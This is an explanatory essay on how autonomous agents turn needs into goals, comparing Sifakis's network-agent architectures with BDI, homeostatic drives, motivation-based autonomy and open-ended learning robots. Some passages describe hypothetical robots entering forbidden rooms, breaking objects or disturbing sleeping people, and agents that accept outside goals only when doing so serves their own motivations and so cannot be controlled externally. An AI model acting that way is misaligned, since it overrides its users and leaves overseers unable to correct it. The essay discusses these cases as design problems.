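# How autonomous agents choose new goals: from needs to goals under feasibility limits

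## The steps from a need to a goal

An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals with little or no human help. Self-driving cars are a familiar example, and software that runs a telecoms network without an engineer would be another. Developers or users decide what an agent is for, which is its purpose (or mission), and give it many of its goals, but the agent has to set some goals itself. Suppose a self-driving car's battery runs low while it is taking a passenger across town. Nobody told the car to charge, but it has to charge somewhere to reach the destination, and there may be several places where it could.

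To get from the low battery to a particular charging station, the agent has to detect that something it depends on is failing, find goals that would fix the problem, discard those it cannot carry out, and pick one of the rest. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, has set out two versions of such a scheme. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that would take over the daily operation and maintenance of a telecoms network from engineers. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) extends the scheme to agents in general. A reference architecture lists the functions an agent needs and each function's inputs and outputs, but leaves open whether a rule engine, a neural network or ordinary software performs them.

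### A private line that slows down

In an example from Sifakis and colleagues, a customer uses a private line, which is a dedicated high-bandwidth connection across an optical network. Messages on the line pass through network elements (the equipment at the nodes) 1, 4, 5 and 9, in that order. Element 4 now carries more services than it used to, and its hardware is ageing. The line's average latency, the time a message takes to cross it, has risen from 6 to 9.5 milliseconds, and the customer requires less than 10.

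The service still meets its requirement, and an alarm set at 10 ms would not go off. The agent responsible for the line is in the network management system, which oversees all the elements in its part of the network and keeps a current record of their state in World Knowledge, the architecture's store of everything the agent knows. A function called Agent Purpose compares this record with a list of operating conditions, which the agent's own state must meet if it is to fulfil its purpose. One of them is latency below 10 ms on this line. Agent Purpose detects that latency is climbing and is within half a millisecond of the limit, so it generates a need, which is a call for action. The paper's general definition ties needs to conditions that have already failed, but the example shows that a condition about to fail can also generate a need.

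Intent Management looks for a way to meet a need by sending it to World Knowledge as a query. World Knowledge returns a meta-goal, which is the set of alternative goals that would each meet the need, and feasibility limits, which are anything that rules a goal out. These limits include the operational design domain (the range of conditions for which designers built and approved the system), norms (legal, ethical or organisational rules about what the agent may, must or must not do) and what engineers have learnt from running networks. For the slow line, Intent Management must check whether reducing latency falls within the operational design domain, how important the line is, whether any legal or ethical consideration rules out the reduction, and how similar cases went in the past. If the meta-goal fails any of these checks, the process stops.

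It does pass, and the meta-goal holds three goals:

- create a new working route to replace the current one;
- raise the priority of this line on the elements it passes through;
- upgrade the hardware of element 4.

Sifakis and colleagues call these "sub-goals" of the meta-goal. The term is slightly misleading, because an agent normally has to achieve every sub-goal to achieve the goal above them, but a meta-goal requires only one.

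Meta-goal Management goes through the concrete goals and returns those that the agent could achieve. Choice of Goals then compares these using a value system, the scales and rules by which the agent weighs the costs, benefits and risks of its options. (The worked example combines the two functions under the name "Goal Choosing", but the definitions keep them separate.) The new route needs only idle capacity on other elements, and the agent estimates that it would cut latency by more than 3 ms, which would bring the line back under 6.5 ms. New hardware would cut latency the most, but it scores low on feasibility because a person would normally have to go and install it. Sifakis and colleagues give no estimate of the cost or effect of higher priority, so they leave unexplained why the new route is better than what sounds like a change of settings.

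The agent selects the new route as its operational goal, the one goal it takes from the meta-goal and passes on for planning and execution. Goal Management treats it like any other goal. It decides which of the agent's goals apply at the moment and which can be pursued together, using a predictive model that maps the states the network could enter next and what the agent could do in each. Planning then computes a control policy. Unlike a list of commands, a policy specifies what to do for each way the environment might respond. Here, the policy is to set up the route 1-2-5-9 by creating and deleting cross-connections between the logical ports of the elements. The line's traffic leaves element 4, the load there falls, and latency drops.

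If the network had hardly any idle capacity, perhaps none of the three goals would be feasible, or none would do enough good. The agent might then conclude that it cannot achieve the meta-goal, and an engineer might have to step in.

The goal of moving this line from element 4 to element 2 is new in the sense that nobody gave it to the agent. However, World Knowledge already contains a list of possible goals and a list of needs, each with its meta-goal, before anything goes wrong. The agent decides, without being asked, to pursue one of the possible goals.

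### Reactive and proactive behaviour

Everything up to the choice of the new route is part of what Sifakis and colleagues call proactive behaviour, which manages the agent's own state. Goal Management and Planning belong to reactive behaviour, which responds to the outside world and can run without any need arising. Its cycle begins with Perception, which turns raw signals from the network (traffic figures, alarms, logs, weather) into a description of the current situation. Reflection then looks up the relevant context in World Knowledge and builds the predictive model. Goal Management and Planning follow, as before.

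A private line can also fail suddenly, and then the reactive side deals with it alone. Some lines have "1+1" service, which sends every message over two routes at once, a working route and a protection route. The receiving element uses the signal from the working route. Suppose a port on element 3 fails and takes the working route down. Within milliseconds, the receiving element switches to the protection route. The customer loses nothing, but the line now has no backup, and a second failure would cut it off. Within seconds, the management agent deletes the failed route and finds a new protection route. It builds a route, as it did for the slow line, but without drawing up alternatives or weighing benefits against drawbacks, because the "1+1" requirement already sets the goal of restoring the second route.

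Sifakis and colleagues propose that a network's designers assign events to different kinds of behaviour by frequency and urgency. Reactive behaviour handles frequent or urgent events, proactive behaviour handles rarer and less urgent ones, and people handle whatever proactive behaviour does not cover. A fibre failure is rare but can interrupt service at once, so reactive behaviour handles it, while proactive behaviour handles the slow ageing of a fibre. In a newly built network with few failures, proactive behaviour may be quick enough to restore services after a fault, but once the equipment ages and the load grows, reactive behaviour may have to take over. The agent therefore deliberates over alternative goals only where there is time, and it may have less time for this when the network is under strain.

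The proactive half is optional for agents inside single network elements, because they have little computing power and limited knowledge, and the management agent above them can do that work for them.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "proactive" differently, to describe behaviour that an agent initiates itself. It uses "reflective" for behaviour that responds to the agent's own condition, such as its confidence or its failures. By those definitions, the agent that rescued the slow line is closest to reflective. It may also be proactive, but that doesn't follow from its being reflective.

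### Where people can step in

In the 2025 design, an engineer can intervene at almost any point through a Human-Agent Interaction module that accepts ordinary language. New intents and conditions go to Intent Management and trigger proactive behaviour. New goals go straight to Goal Management. Direct actions, such as configuration commands, go to the Decision-Making module for execution. Engineers can also send the Self-Awareness module feedback that the agent is supposed to learn from, and they keep the authority to take over the whole system whenever they think it necessary.

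How much the agent decides depends on where an engineer intervenes. If the engineer tells it that the private line must from now on stay below 8 ms, this adds a condition, and the agent still has to find the alternatives and choose among them. If the engineer orders a new route, the choice is already made. That goal enters after Meta-goal Management and Choice of Goals, so the agent does not apply the cost-benefit analysis it uses on its own candidates. Sifakis and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which people generate intents and goals for both proactive and reactive behaviour, and proactive behaviour in turn generates goals for reactive behaviour. People also remain responsible for repairing and replacing hardware, so the agent can select "upgrade element 4", the third goal for the slow line, but has to ask somebody to carry it out.

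### What the 2026 version changes

The 2025 architecture has seven modules. Situation Awareness and Decision-Making produce reactive behaviour, while Self-Awareness and Choice-Making produce proactive behaviour. Two more handle interaction with people and with other agents, and World Knowledge supports the other six. Sifakis reduces this to three modules around a knowledge base. Perception becomes a separate module, a reactive module combines situation awareness and decision making, and a proactive module combines self-awareness and choice. He lists no module for human interaction and does not specify where an engineer's goals would enter the architecture.

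| Function in 2025 | Takes in | Passes on | Where the work sits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Purpose | the agent's state | a need | proactive module, Self-Awareness |
| Intent Management | the need and the feasibility limits | a meta-goal | proactive module, Self-Awareness, but without the check on limits |
| Meta-goal Management | the meta-goal | the achievable goals | proactive module, Choice Making |
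| Choice of Goals | the achievable goals and the value system | one new goal | proactive module, Choice Making |
| Goal Management | the new goal and the predictive model | the goals to pursue now | reactive module, Decision Making |
| Planning | a goal to pursue | a plan of action | reactive module, Decision Making |

Sifakis covers operating conditions in much more detail, dividing them into four types: survival, safety and security, self-fulfilment, and social recognition. His usual example is the battery of a self-driving car. If the charge drops below 15%, the car assembles a meta-goal with three options (recharge at station A, recharge at station B or return to base) and picks the most advantageous. A year earlier, however, Sifakis and colleagues gave a low battery as an example of an event that calls for human intervention.

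Sifakis also distinguishes more sharply between two parts of an agent's environment: the World, which lies outside the agent, and the Self, which consists of its own hardware, software and knowledge. Operating conditions concern the Self, which makes the private line hard to classify. In 2025 the agent's state included the resources and performance figures of the whole network under its control, so a slow line was a fact about the agent. Under the newer boundary, one could argue that the optical network belongs to the World, in which case the reactive module would handle a slow line and no need would arise. But Sifakis does allow an operating condition to depend on performance indicators, so a slow line might still give rise to a need. He does not return to the private line, so the question remains open.

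The 2026 version also changes what happens when an agent can do nothing about a need. The intent to correct a malfunction arises only if the meta-goal is not empty, so an agent whose operating condition has failed, and which knows of no goal that would restore it, forms no intent to act. This is close to the 2025 rule, under which Intent Management first determines whether the agent can satisfy the need at all. But the checks on feasibility and norms now take place in Choice Making, after the intent has arisen. Sifakis illustrates this with an agent that exchanges messages and has less than 10% of its buffer free. It could clear old messages, enlarge the buffer or ask other agents to send less. There is no memory to spare, so it rules out enlarging the buffer and settles on clearing old messages. If all three options had failed the check, the agent would have had an intent but no goal. The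 2026 text does not cover that case, whereas in the 2025 version an engineer is needed.

The newer paper also sorts goals into two categories. An invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, must hold at all times. A transient goal, such as parking the car, answering a message or charging the battery to 80%, ends once the agent achieves it. An agent needs transient goals to get things done and invariant goals to stay safe while doing them. The proactive module always passes the goal it produces to the reactive module as a transient goal. A car on its way to charge at station B therefore still has to avoid collisions, and it can drop the goal once it has finished charging.

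Sifakis insists that operating conditions are not goals. They are what the car needs before it can pursue any goal, such as a charged battery and working brakes. The distinction is clear enough for brakes but less so for the private line, whose 10 ms latency limit looks much like one of his own examples of an invariant goal, keeping performance above a certain threshold. If the limit is an invariant goal, Planning must respect it in every plan, whereas if it is an operating condition, its failure starts a search for a new goal. A network operator would presumably want both effects.

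### The belief-desire-intention model

The best-known older account of how an artificial agent decides what to do is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which programmers based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human practical reasoning. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, possibly wrongly. Desires are states of affairs it would like to bring about. Intentions are desires it has committed to, which in software means it has begun to execute a plan. Commitment saves effort because the agent can ignore options that are inconsistent with what it already intends. A BDI program runs in a loop: it collects the options that recent events have opened up, selects among them, updates its intentions, executes them, takes in new events, and drops whatever has failed or become impossible.

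Sifakis acknowledges common ground with BDI but states four differences. BDI agents retrieve plans from a prewritten library, whereas his agent computes plans as it interacts with its environment. BDI has no explicit account of perception and takes as given the events that update an agent's beliefs. BDI agents mostly react to events, whereas his has a module that continuously monitors the agent's own state and generates meta-goals. Norms constrain planning and choice throughout his architecture but are not a core part of standard BDI.

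These contrasts apply more to the textbook BDI model than to the systems programmers have built from it. A BDI system can use an external planner instead of a plan library, and its events can originate inside the agent as well as outside. In 2001, the BOID architecture added obligations to beliefs, desires and intentions. A competent BDI programmer could define an internal event for a low battery, attach three plans to it, and get something that behaves much like the car in the example. The scheme still seems distinctive in requiring self-monitoring, which BDI leaves to the programmer, and in having the agent compare goals before it starts on any plan.

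### Implementation and tests

Sifakis and colleagues use the private line as an illustration. They assume the latencies and the 3 ms saving, and report no experiment. They want the architecture to cover every function a network agent could reasonably need, and accept that they can only support its completeness empirically, by showing that existing solutions fit into it. Sifakis calls the 2026 architecture "a theoretical model" and illustrates it with a car and a message-handling agent, also without tests.

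There is one implementation with measurements, an agent for 5G base stations. *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Wang, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first on record. Before sending each block of data, a base station picks a modulation and coding scheme, a setting that trades speed against the risk of errors. The standard method adjusts this setting after phones report which blocks arrived intact. Wu and colleagues compared this method with their agent in a laboratory, using two commercial phones and five runs of five minutes for each scenario. The agent raised average throughput from 308.4 to 320.7 megabits per second, about 4%, when the aim was speed, and cut the share of faulty blocks from 0.059% to 0.009% when the aim was reliability.

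Those are respectable gains over a commercial baseline, though the test conditions were gentle, with signal quality varying by only about one decibel either way. They are hard to relate to the steps from need to goal, because the tested agent is simpler than the general design. In that design, Wu and colleagues describe the full sequence: deviations from target, needs, meta-goals, a feasibility check and a cost-benefit choice. In the tested agent, the self-awareness module is a language model that converts an operator's instruction into the three weights that the controller should give to errors, throughput and delay. One sample instruction is for extreme reliability, and its weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The choice-making module is a neural network, trained by trial and error, that selects one of 28 transmission settings. The base station then executes the selection without any planning,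 subject to a few safety rules. The tested agent therefore starts from a person's instruction instead of a failing operating condition, and it chooses among actions instead of goals.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed. Without the network that forecasts errors on the radio link, the agent did worse than the standard method on both measures, at 305.0 megabits per second and 0.081% faulty blocks. Without retrieval of similar past situations, it still beat the standard method, but by less, at 311.5 megabits per second and 0.012%. They infer from the first result that "proactiveness" is the main source of the gain. But the network they removed forecasts the state of a radio channel, which is part of the outside world, and they place it in the Situation Awareness module, on the reactive side of the 2025 architecture. They did not test the agent without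 the language model or with a different way of choosing, so how much either contributes is unknown.

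## Purpose and needs as the source of new goals

A self-driving car's purpose is to take people where they want to go, and it keeps that purpose as long as it is in service. Its needs are temporary. The car has a need when one of its operating conditions is false, or when it has reason to expect that one soon will be, and the need ends when the condition holds again. Each failing condition produces its own need, so a car with a low battery and a faulty sensor has two. A need doesn't specify how to meet it, while a goal names a particular result to bring about. For example, a low battery creates a need, and charging at station B is a goal that would meet it.

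Unlike a need, a desire in the belief-desire-intention model can exist when nothing is wrong. A drive is a number that measures how urgent a shortfall is. If a rule triggers a need to recharge at 15% charge, a car at 10% and a car at 14% have the same need, but the car at 10% has a stronger drive to recharge.

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) uses "need" differently, to mean a permanent desire that the designer builds into a robot. The paper's example is having a sufficiently charged battery, which remains a need even when the battery is full. Sifakis would call that an operating condition.

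### Four types of operating condition

In Sifakis's classification, survival conditions concern what an agent needs to keep operating: energy, memory, computing power, communication, an intact body, and tolerable temperature and pressure. Safety and security conditions concern faults in its hardware and software, and attacks on them. A sensor or diagnostic program can detect the state of most of these conditions directly, although a competent intruder will try to prevent this.

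Self-fulfilment conditions concern the agent's ability to learn and adapt. Sifakis describes a car whose map is several years old. No component is broken, but the car navigates less and less well as the city changes. He considers this type of condition the hardest because the agent has to recognise its own limitations. A designer could use a proxy for those limitations, such as the map's age or how often the road differs from the map. Age can be misleading, though, because an old map of a village may be fine while a recent map of a building site is useless.

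Social recognition conditions concern whether other agents accept the agent as one they can work with. In Sifakis's example, a factory delivery robot has the condition "other agents accept my delivery assignments as reliable". Its sensors malfunction and it leaves several packages in the wrong places, so the warehouse management system, the receiving robots and the human supervisors may stop trusting it. The robot detects this and considers three goals: request a diagnostic check of its sensors, offer a series of test deliveries, or ask people to verify its future deliveries. It selects one by comparing them on time, energy and the urgency of pending deliveries.

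This case fits the scheme badly because operating conditions are supposed to concern the agent's internal state, while trust is a state of the other agents, which belong to the outside world. The robot can only infer trust from signs such as unanswered requests or jobs that go to another robot. These signs arrive late and can have innocent explanations, such as a quiet afternoon. Sifakis doesn't explain how the robot can tell whether it has lost the other agents' trust.

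The condition also requires only that others accept the robot as reliable, not that it be reliable. Sifakis lists adjusting the agent's communication style among the remedies for lost recognition, but for a robot with broken sensors that would be the wrong fix even if it restored recognition. His three candidate goals are better because each would reveal the fault or catch its effects, but the condition's wording gives no reason to prefer them. The broken sensors also violate a safety condition, and a working self-test would have produced a need before the first package went astray. Lost trust is therefore probably most useful as evidence of a fault that the agent's own checks have missed.

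Other researchers divide needs similarly. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who builds on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, derives an agent's goals from three groups of needs: existence (energy, cooling, computing power), contact with others, and new knowledge. As *AGI and Reflexivity* (2016) summarises the approach, a need that is not sufficiently satisfied creates a goal with a higher or lower priority. In Psi theory, an urge is the signal of an unmet need. Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish homeostatic needs (the state of the battery, wheels and gripper), social needs and needs to learn. Their social needs are easier to measure than Sifakis's, which involve trust, something a camera cannot detect. One of their imaginary robots satisfies its social need whenever it reaches a smiling human, and a camera can detect a smile.

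### Thresholds, forecasts and drives

The simplest way to compute a need is to compare a reading with a fixed limit. Such a rule is easy to check and takes very little computation. But if the limit is 15% and the charge hovers around it, the need will switch on and off repeatedly, so engineers commonly use a second, higher limit for switching off. Sifakis's car gets the same effect from the goal of charging to 80%. A fixed limit also ignores circumstances. A 15% charge is enough when a charger is nearby, but may be far too little when the nearest one is a long way off.

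A forecast can take circumstances into account. Suppose a car has 22% of its charge left, uses 1% every 2 km, and is about to pass the last charger for 50 km. The charge is above the limit, but the car would stop after 44 km, so it ought to have a need now. The private line's need also comes from a forecast, although the 2025 definition strictly requires a failure. The two can be reconciled using Sifakis's newer text, which allows operating conditions that AI monitors generate to predict failures. If the condition is that *forecast* latency stays below 10 milliseconds, the rising trend violates it today and the definition is met.

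Forecasting produces false alarms. An agent that reroutes a line because of a trend that would have levelled off uses up spare capacity unnecessarily. Sifakis and colleagues recommend conventional machine learning or rule-based systems for monitors of this kind. They advise against large language models, arguing that the probability of an error grows exponentially with the length of the interaction, but they offer no measurements to support this.

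A drive gives a quantity, whereas a threshold or a forecast gives a yes or a no. The best worked-out formula for a drive comes from the study of animals. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) tried to connect the theory of how animals keep variables such as temperature and glucose near a set point with reinforcement learning, which describes how animals learn to get rewards. Neither theory explains what makes an outcome rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

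Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the current values of the variables, and s₁, s₂ and so on their set points. The drive D is the distance between the two:

D = ( |s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive rises with a shortfall. If both are 1, the drive is the sum of the shortfalls, so a meal that supplies 2 units of energy is worth 2 to both a starving animal and a slightly hungry one. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin require n to be greater than m, and m greater than 1. (They call the case where both are 1 the Euclidean distance, but with more than one variable that would require both to be 2.)

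Take n = 4 and m = 2, values chosen here only to keep the arithmetic simple, and give the same 2-unit meal to an animal in four different states:

| Energy short by | Water short by | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 18.36 | 9.85 | 8.51 |
| 2 | 3 | 9.85 | 9.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 4.00 | −4.00 |

The meal is ten times as rewarding to the thirsty animal when it is 4 units short of energy as when it is 2 units short. Thirst makes food less rewarding, so the reward in the first row is lower than in the third. Eating makes an animal that needs nothing worse off, because the meal pushes it past its set point.

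Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises these rewards stays as close as possible to its set points, provided that it gives later rewards less weight (discounting). Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the drives in between cancel out. An animal that starved for a week and then ate its fill would earn the same total as one that had never gone hungry. With a discount factor γ below 1, and time in discrete steps, the total is instead the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives, so any time spent far from the set point lowers the total. An engineer who gave a robot this kind of reward without discounting could not be sure that it would keep its battery charged during a shift.

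An agent that learns from such rewards can come to act before anything is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days as the animals learnt to warm themselves when the cue came. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with 500 simulated agents that could either start a warming response or do nothing, and that learnt from the drive alone. The agents therefore acquired something like a forecast without a separate forecasting component, but this forecast could be wrong, as it was when they overheated on the ninth day.

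A drive assigns values to outcomes, but it isn't a goal, because a simple learner can act on those values without representing a particular result to aim for. It also merges all the variables into one number, so plenty of one can partly make up for a shortage of another in the agent's choices. Sifakis keeps the conditions separate, which makes the agent's actions easier to explain afterwards, but he then needs a separate way to determine how urgent each need is. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes a mixed design in which the agent has explicit goals and uses the intensity of drives to select among them.

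### Motivations that derive from no further goal

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, two British computer scientists, made the ability to generate goals the definition of autonomy. They set out the idea in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995) and defended it again with Steve Munroe in *Autonomy*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is an agent if it serves a goal, even if it has no idea of the goal. A cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, and so is a robot that rivets panels onto an aircraft.
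2. The cup and the riveting robot did not create the goals they serve. They adopted them from another agent.
3. That agent may have adopted its goal from yet another, but the chain cannot go back for ever.
4. Some agents must therefore create goals themselves.
5. What they create goals from cannot be one more goal, or the question of where it came from would return. It has to be a motivation, which is a desire or preference that does not derive from anything further.

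On this view, an autonomous agent is one that generates its own goals from motivations. Luck and colleagues use greed to illustrate the difference between a motivation and a goal. Greed doesn't describe a state of the world to bring about, but it can be the reason an agent adopts the goal of robbing a bank.

The argument shows that goals have to start somewhere, but not that they have to start in a machine. If a factory owner wants tyres fitted to cars, the chain of goals can start with her, and every robot on the production line can be a server. Motivations are also defined as deriving from nothing further, and this definition cannot show that any actual system has them.

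Luck and d'Inverno describe a tyre-fitting robot with three motivations: achievement (getting tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally generates goals of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace these with the goal of recharging, and when it has worked so long that it risks overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary with the robot's state. The robot acts on a motivation when that motivation's strength passes a threshold, or acts on whichever is strongest.

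Like the network agent of Sifakis and colleagues, the robot generates goals by retrieving them from a store of goals it already knows. A function scores every set of goals in the store by how much achieving that set would serve the robot's motivations, given the goals the robot already has. The robot then adds the highest-scoring set to its current goals.

Under this definition, an agent is either autonomous or not, and it can be autonomous while depending on others. A robot that has to ask a person to plug it in is still autonomous if the goal of charging came from its own hunger. Luck and colleagues hold that an autonomous agent adopts somebody else's goal only when doing so serves its own motivations, so other agents have to negotiate with it or persuade it. By contrast, an engineer can give the network agent a goal directly. Luck and colleagues accept that nobody can control an agent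 from outside if it is autonomous in their strong sense. They suggest that designers control it in advance by choosing motivations that will guide it, and they warn that this kind of autonomy could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile system.

### Are a designer's motivations the agent's own?

If a designer chooses an agent's motivations, the resulting goals may not really be the agent's own. *What is an intelligent system?* notes that an agent's internal goals typically derive from criteria its developers established, or are steps towards some larger goal.

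Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent can judge its own success from whether the standard of success is its own. They write from the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which holds that things matter to a living creature because it has to keep itself alive. An image classifier trained on labelled examples meets neither test. A control system can judge its own success because it continuously measures how far it is from its target, but somebody else sets the target. A reinforcement learner can also judge a course of action by its later consequences, but its reward function comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton think that agents that reward themselves for learning move towards standards of their own, but that no artificial agent has such standards yet. By their test, the tyre-fitting robot can judge its own success, but the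 standard it uses is somebody else's.

Animals, like robots, did not choose their motivations. Evolution gave them hunger, and Baldassarre and colleagues compare a robot's built-in needs to such inherited motivations. If an animal's hunger can be its own even though the animal did not choose it, we cannot conclude that a robot's hunger isn't its own just because a designer installed it.

Animals and machines also differ in what happens when a need goes unmet. An animal that stops eating eventually dies, while a car with a flat battery remains the same car and works again once somebody charges it. The flat battery counts as a failure because people want the car to go somewhere. Sifakis implies this when he defines an operating condition as something the agent requires to fulfil its mission. In his scheme, needs derive from the agent's purpose, which comes from people. A car that followed the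 scheme would therefore not be autonomous by the standard of Luck and colleagues, unless one counts only what the car itself represents and ignores its designers' reasons. The tyre-fitting robot avoids this problem only because its designers listed hunger as a motivation in its own right, alongside the work.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. They mention battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as possibilities, which are similar to Sifakis's conditions of survival, safety and self-fulfilment.

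*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) starts with agents that follow rules and have no goals or motivations. It proposes algorithms by which these agents could come to see their own behaviour as if goals directed it. An agent becomes goal-directed only if it then adopts the goals it has discovered. No designer has given it a motivation, but a designer still influences its goals by writing the rules in which it discovers them.

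Luck and colleagues' definition is still useful for identifying where in a system goals are made. If a robot does something unexpected, it helps to know whether to look at its instructions or its motivations. But the definition does not imply that the robot has ends of its own in the way a person does.

### Goals that start with a surprise

In goal-driven autonomy, another approach to goal formation, the agent predicts the result of each step of its plan and compares the prediction with what it observes. If the two differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and decides what priority to give it relative to its existing goals. ARTUE, an agent that Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha presented in 2010, worked this way in a naval strategy simulation.

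Surprises and needs do not always coincide. A ship on a supply run may come across a vessel in distress. All the ship's operating conditions hold, so it has no need in Sifakis's sense, but a good agent would at least consider a rescue. A battery that drains as predicted causes no surprise, however low it gets, so an agent that formed goals only in response to surprises could run out of power unless its original plan included a stop to charge.

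A mismatch between what the agent expects and what it observes also gives it no reason to act. An unexpectedly empty road, for example, usually calls for no new goal. Somebody has to specify which surprises matter and how to respond to them, so the agent's goals again depend on the designer's preferences.

### Purposes that people set

In open-ended learning, robots learn without an assigned task, motivated by novelty, surprise and growing competence. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that such a robot can become fixated on whatever it finds interesting. It may spend its time on skills its owner has no use for, or search somebody's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. They propose to guide the robot with a purpose, meaning whatever its designers or users want from it.

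The robot represents a purpose internally as a desire. A desire built in by the designer is called a need, and one learned from a user is called a mission. Neither depends on a particular place. The mission "fruit sorted into different containers" can become the goal of apples in a pot and pears on a plate in one kitchen, and of bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in another. A robot can therefore acquire a new goal by arriving somewhere new, even if no operating condition has failed and nothing unexpected has happened.

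Formally, a purpose is a region in a space of possibilities, with a utility for each point. If a user wants apples in a basket on the table, one dimension might be the number of apples in the basket and another the basket's distance from its intended place. A mission is a region in the robot's internal space. A function maps each point of the mission to a point of the purpose and gives it that point's utility. The robot's goals in its current surroundings are the observations that fall within the mission. Mission and purpose are aligned if they correspond to the same states of the world, even though the person and the robot perceive those states with different senses.

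Users may also want different things from the same purpose. One may only need the robot to reliably produce a single arrangement of fruit that counts as sorted, while another may want it to master every such arrangement so that they can pick one later. For the second case, Baldassarre and colleagues measure success by the robot's average competence over all the states that fulfil the purpose. This rewards broad practice, whereas the first case rewards getting very good at one arrangement.

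An imaginary robot in a simple world of people and battery chargers illustrates the scheme. It has a social need, an energy need and, at first, an empty mission. Its user tells it to visit humans during the day, and each daytime visit now earns 1 point on the mission. The robot also keeps visiting people at night, when they are asleep, because nothing in the purpose discourages it. The user adds a second purpose, to recharge at night, hoping to keep the robot free by day. But the robot still gains from recharging by day because its energy need remains. A third purpose forbids night visits, with a penalty of 10 points. A robot that visits someone and recharges on the same night then scores −9 on its mission.

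*AGI and Reflexivity* suggests that deriving goals from needs might let designers avoid the problems of specifying goals directly. This looks optimistic given the night visits, where the user had to correct the purpose twice after seeing how the robot acted on it. A badly specified need would cause the same problem.

In this illustration, the energy need gives the robot utility only while it touches a charger. The utility is 1 minus the battery level, so arriving with 30% charge is worth 0.7. Because the robot loses no utility as its battery runs down, it would maximise utility by arriving nearly empty each time, as long as it didn't get stranded on the way. Keramati and Gutkin's formula avoids this flaw by treating the loss of charge as a punishment equal to the later reward for restoring it. With discounting, the robot then loses by letting its battery run down first.

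Later work uses language models to turn a person's words into motivation for the robot. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a robot that receives a purpose through speech recognition, identifies the objects in front of it and uses a language model to pick out the relevant ones. The robot still generates its own tasks, but practises them on those objects. The simulated tests used an arm, a gripper, a camera and a mixture of relevant and distracting objects. The purpose directs the robot's attention, but the robot doesn't yet have a measure of how urgent the purpose is.

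*From Language to Drives* (2026) takes that further step. The system discusses the purpose with the user until it is clear, turns it into a mission that fits the setting, and then turns the mission into a drive, a function that computes how urgent the mission is. Needs and missions then take the same form, so the system can compare the urgency of a request to sort fruit with that of a low battery. Language models supply the content of the drives, and the motivational system still acts on them. The designers report trials in simulation and on a physical robot, and describe the alignment with users as effective. The conversation is a sensible addition, because the imaginary user above noticed only by watching the robot that the first purpose had left out the sleeping humans, and a few questions beforehand might have brought them up.

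Most robots in use today have a specific job and no freedom to choose new goals. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), open-ended learning is far from what applied robotics currently needs, but it is useful where tasks are underspecified or surroundings change, because the robot can learn skills that nobody anticipated at design time. The paper predicts that the difficulties will grow with general-purpose robots, whose users in different settings will have different goals and incentives.

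## Meta-goals, or the sets of goals that would meet a need

A car with a low battery has to achieve only one of the goals in its meta-goal, such as charging at station A or at station B. To park, however, a car has to find a space, drive to it and steer into it, and all three are required.

A goal-plan tree shows both relations. In Airiau's example in *BDI programming*, an agent can reach its goal by plan P1 or plan P2. P1 has two sub-goals, and the agent must achieve both. If it fails at either, it can give up on P1 and try P2.

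A tree for the slow private line would have "reduce the latency" at the top and the three alternatives below it. Sifakis and colleagues call these alternatives "sub-goals" and give the meta-goal as "reducing the latency of the working route", which is the single goal at the top of the tree rather than a set of goals. Sifakis makes the same switch in 2026, when he gives the meta-goal of a car with a low battery as "to restore that condition".

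An agent that has only a set of goals can only go through its members. If it also has a description of what the members have in common, it can test whether some other goal would meet the need and can look for more. Sifakis and colleagues remark that there may be other goals for the slow line besides their three, and an agent would need the description to find them.

### Other uses of the word

Jadex, a platform for programming BDI agents, can create a meta-level goal when several plans suit the same goal. The meta-level goal is to choose among those plans, and a plan written for that purpose compares them and picks one. In Sifakis's scheme, by contrast, a meta-goal is the set of goals the agent chooses from. Robert Wilensky, who wrote about AI planning in the early 1980s, used "meta-goal" for aims that concern planning itself, such as not wasting resources. Most of those aims would belong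 to the value system in Sifakis's scheme.

A Jadex programmer could also write the car's options as several plans for the single goal of recharging. The designer decides whether "charge at station B" is a goal or a plan, and the choice affects what the car does when a road is closed. If it is a goal, the car looks for another way to B. If it is a plan with a fixed route, the plan fails and the car may switch to A.

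### Missing goals and false ones

For a failing condition, let M be the set of all goals that would restore it if the agent achieved them, and let L be the set of goals the agent has. A goal in L but not in M is false, because achieving it would not restore the condition. A goal in M but not in L is missing, and the agent never considers it.

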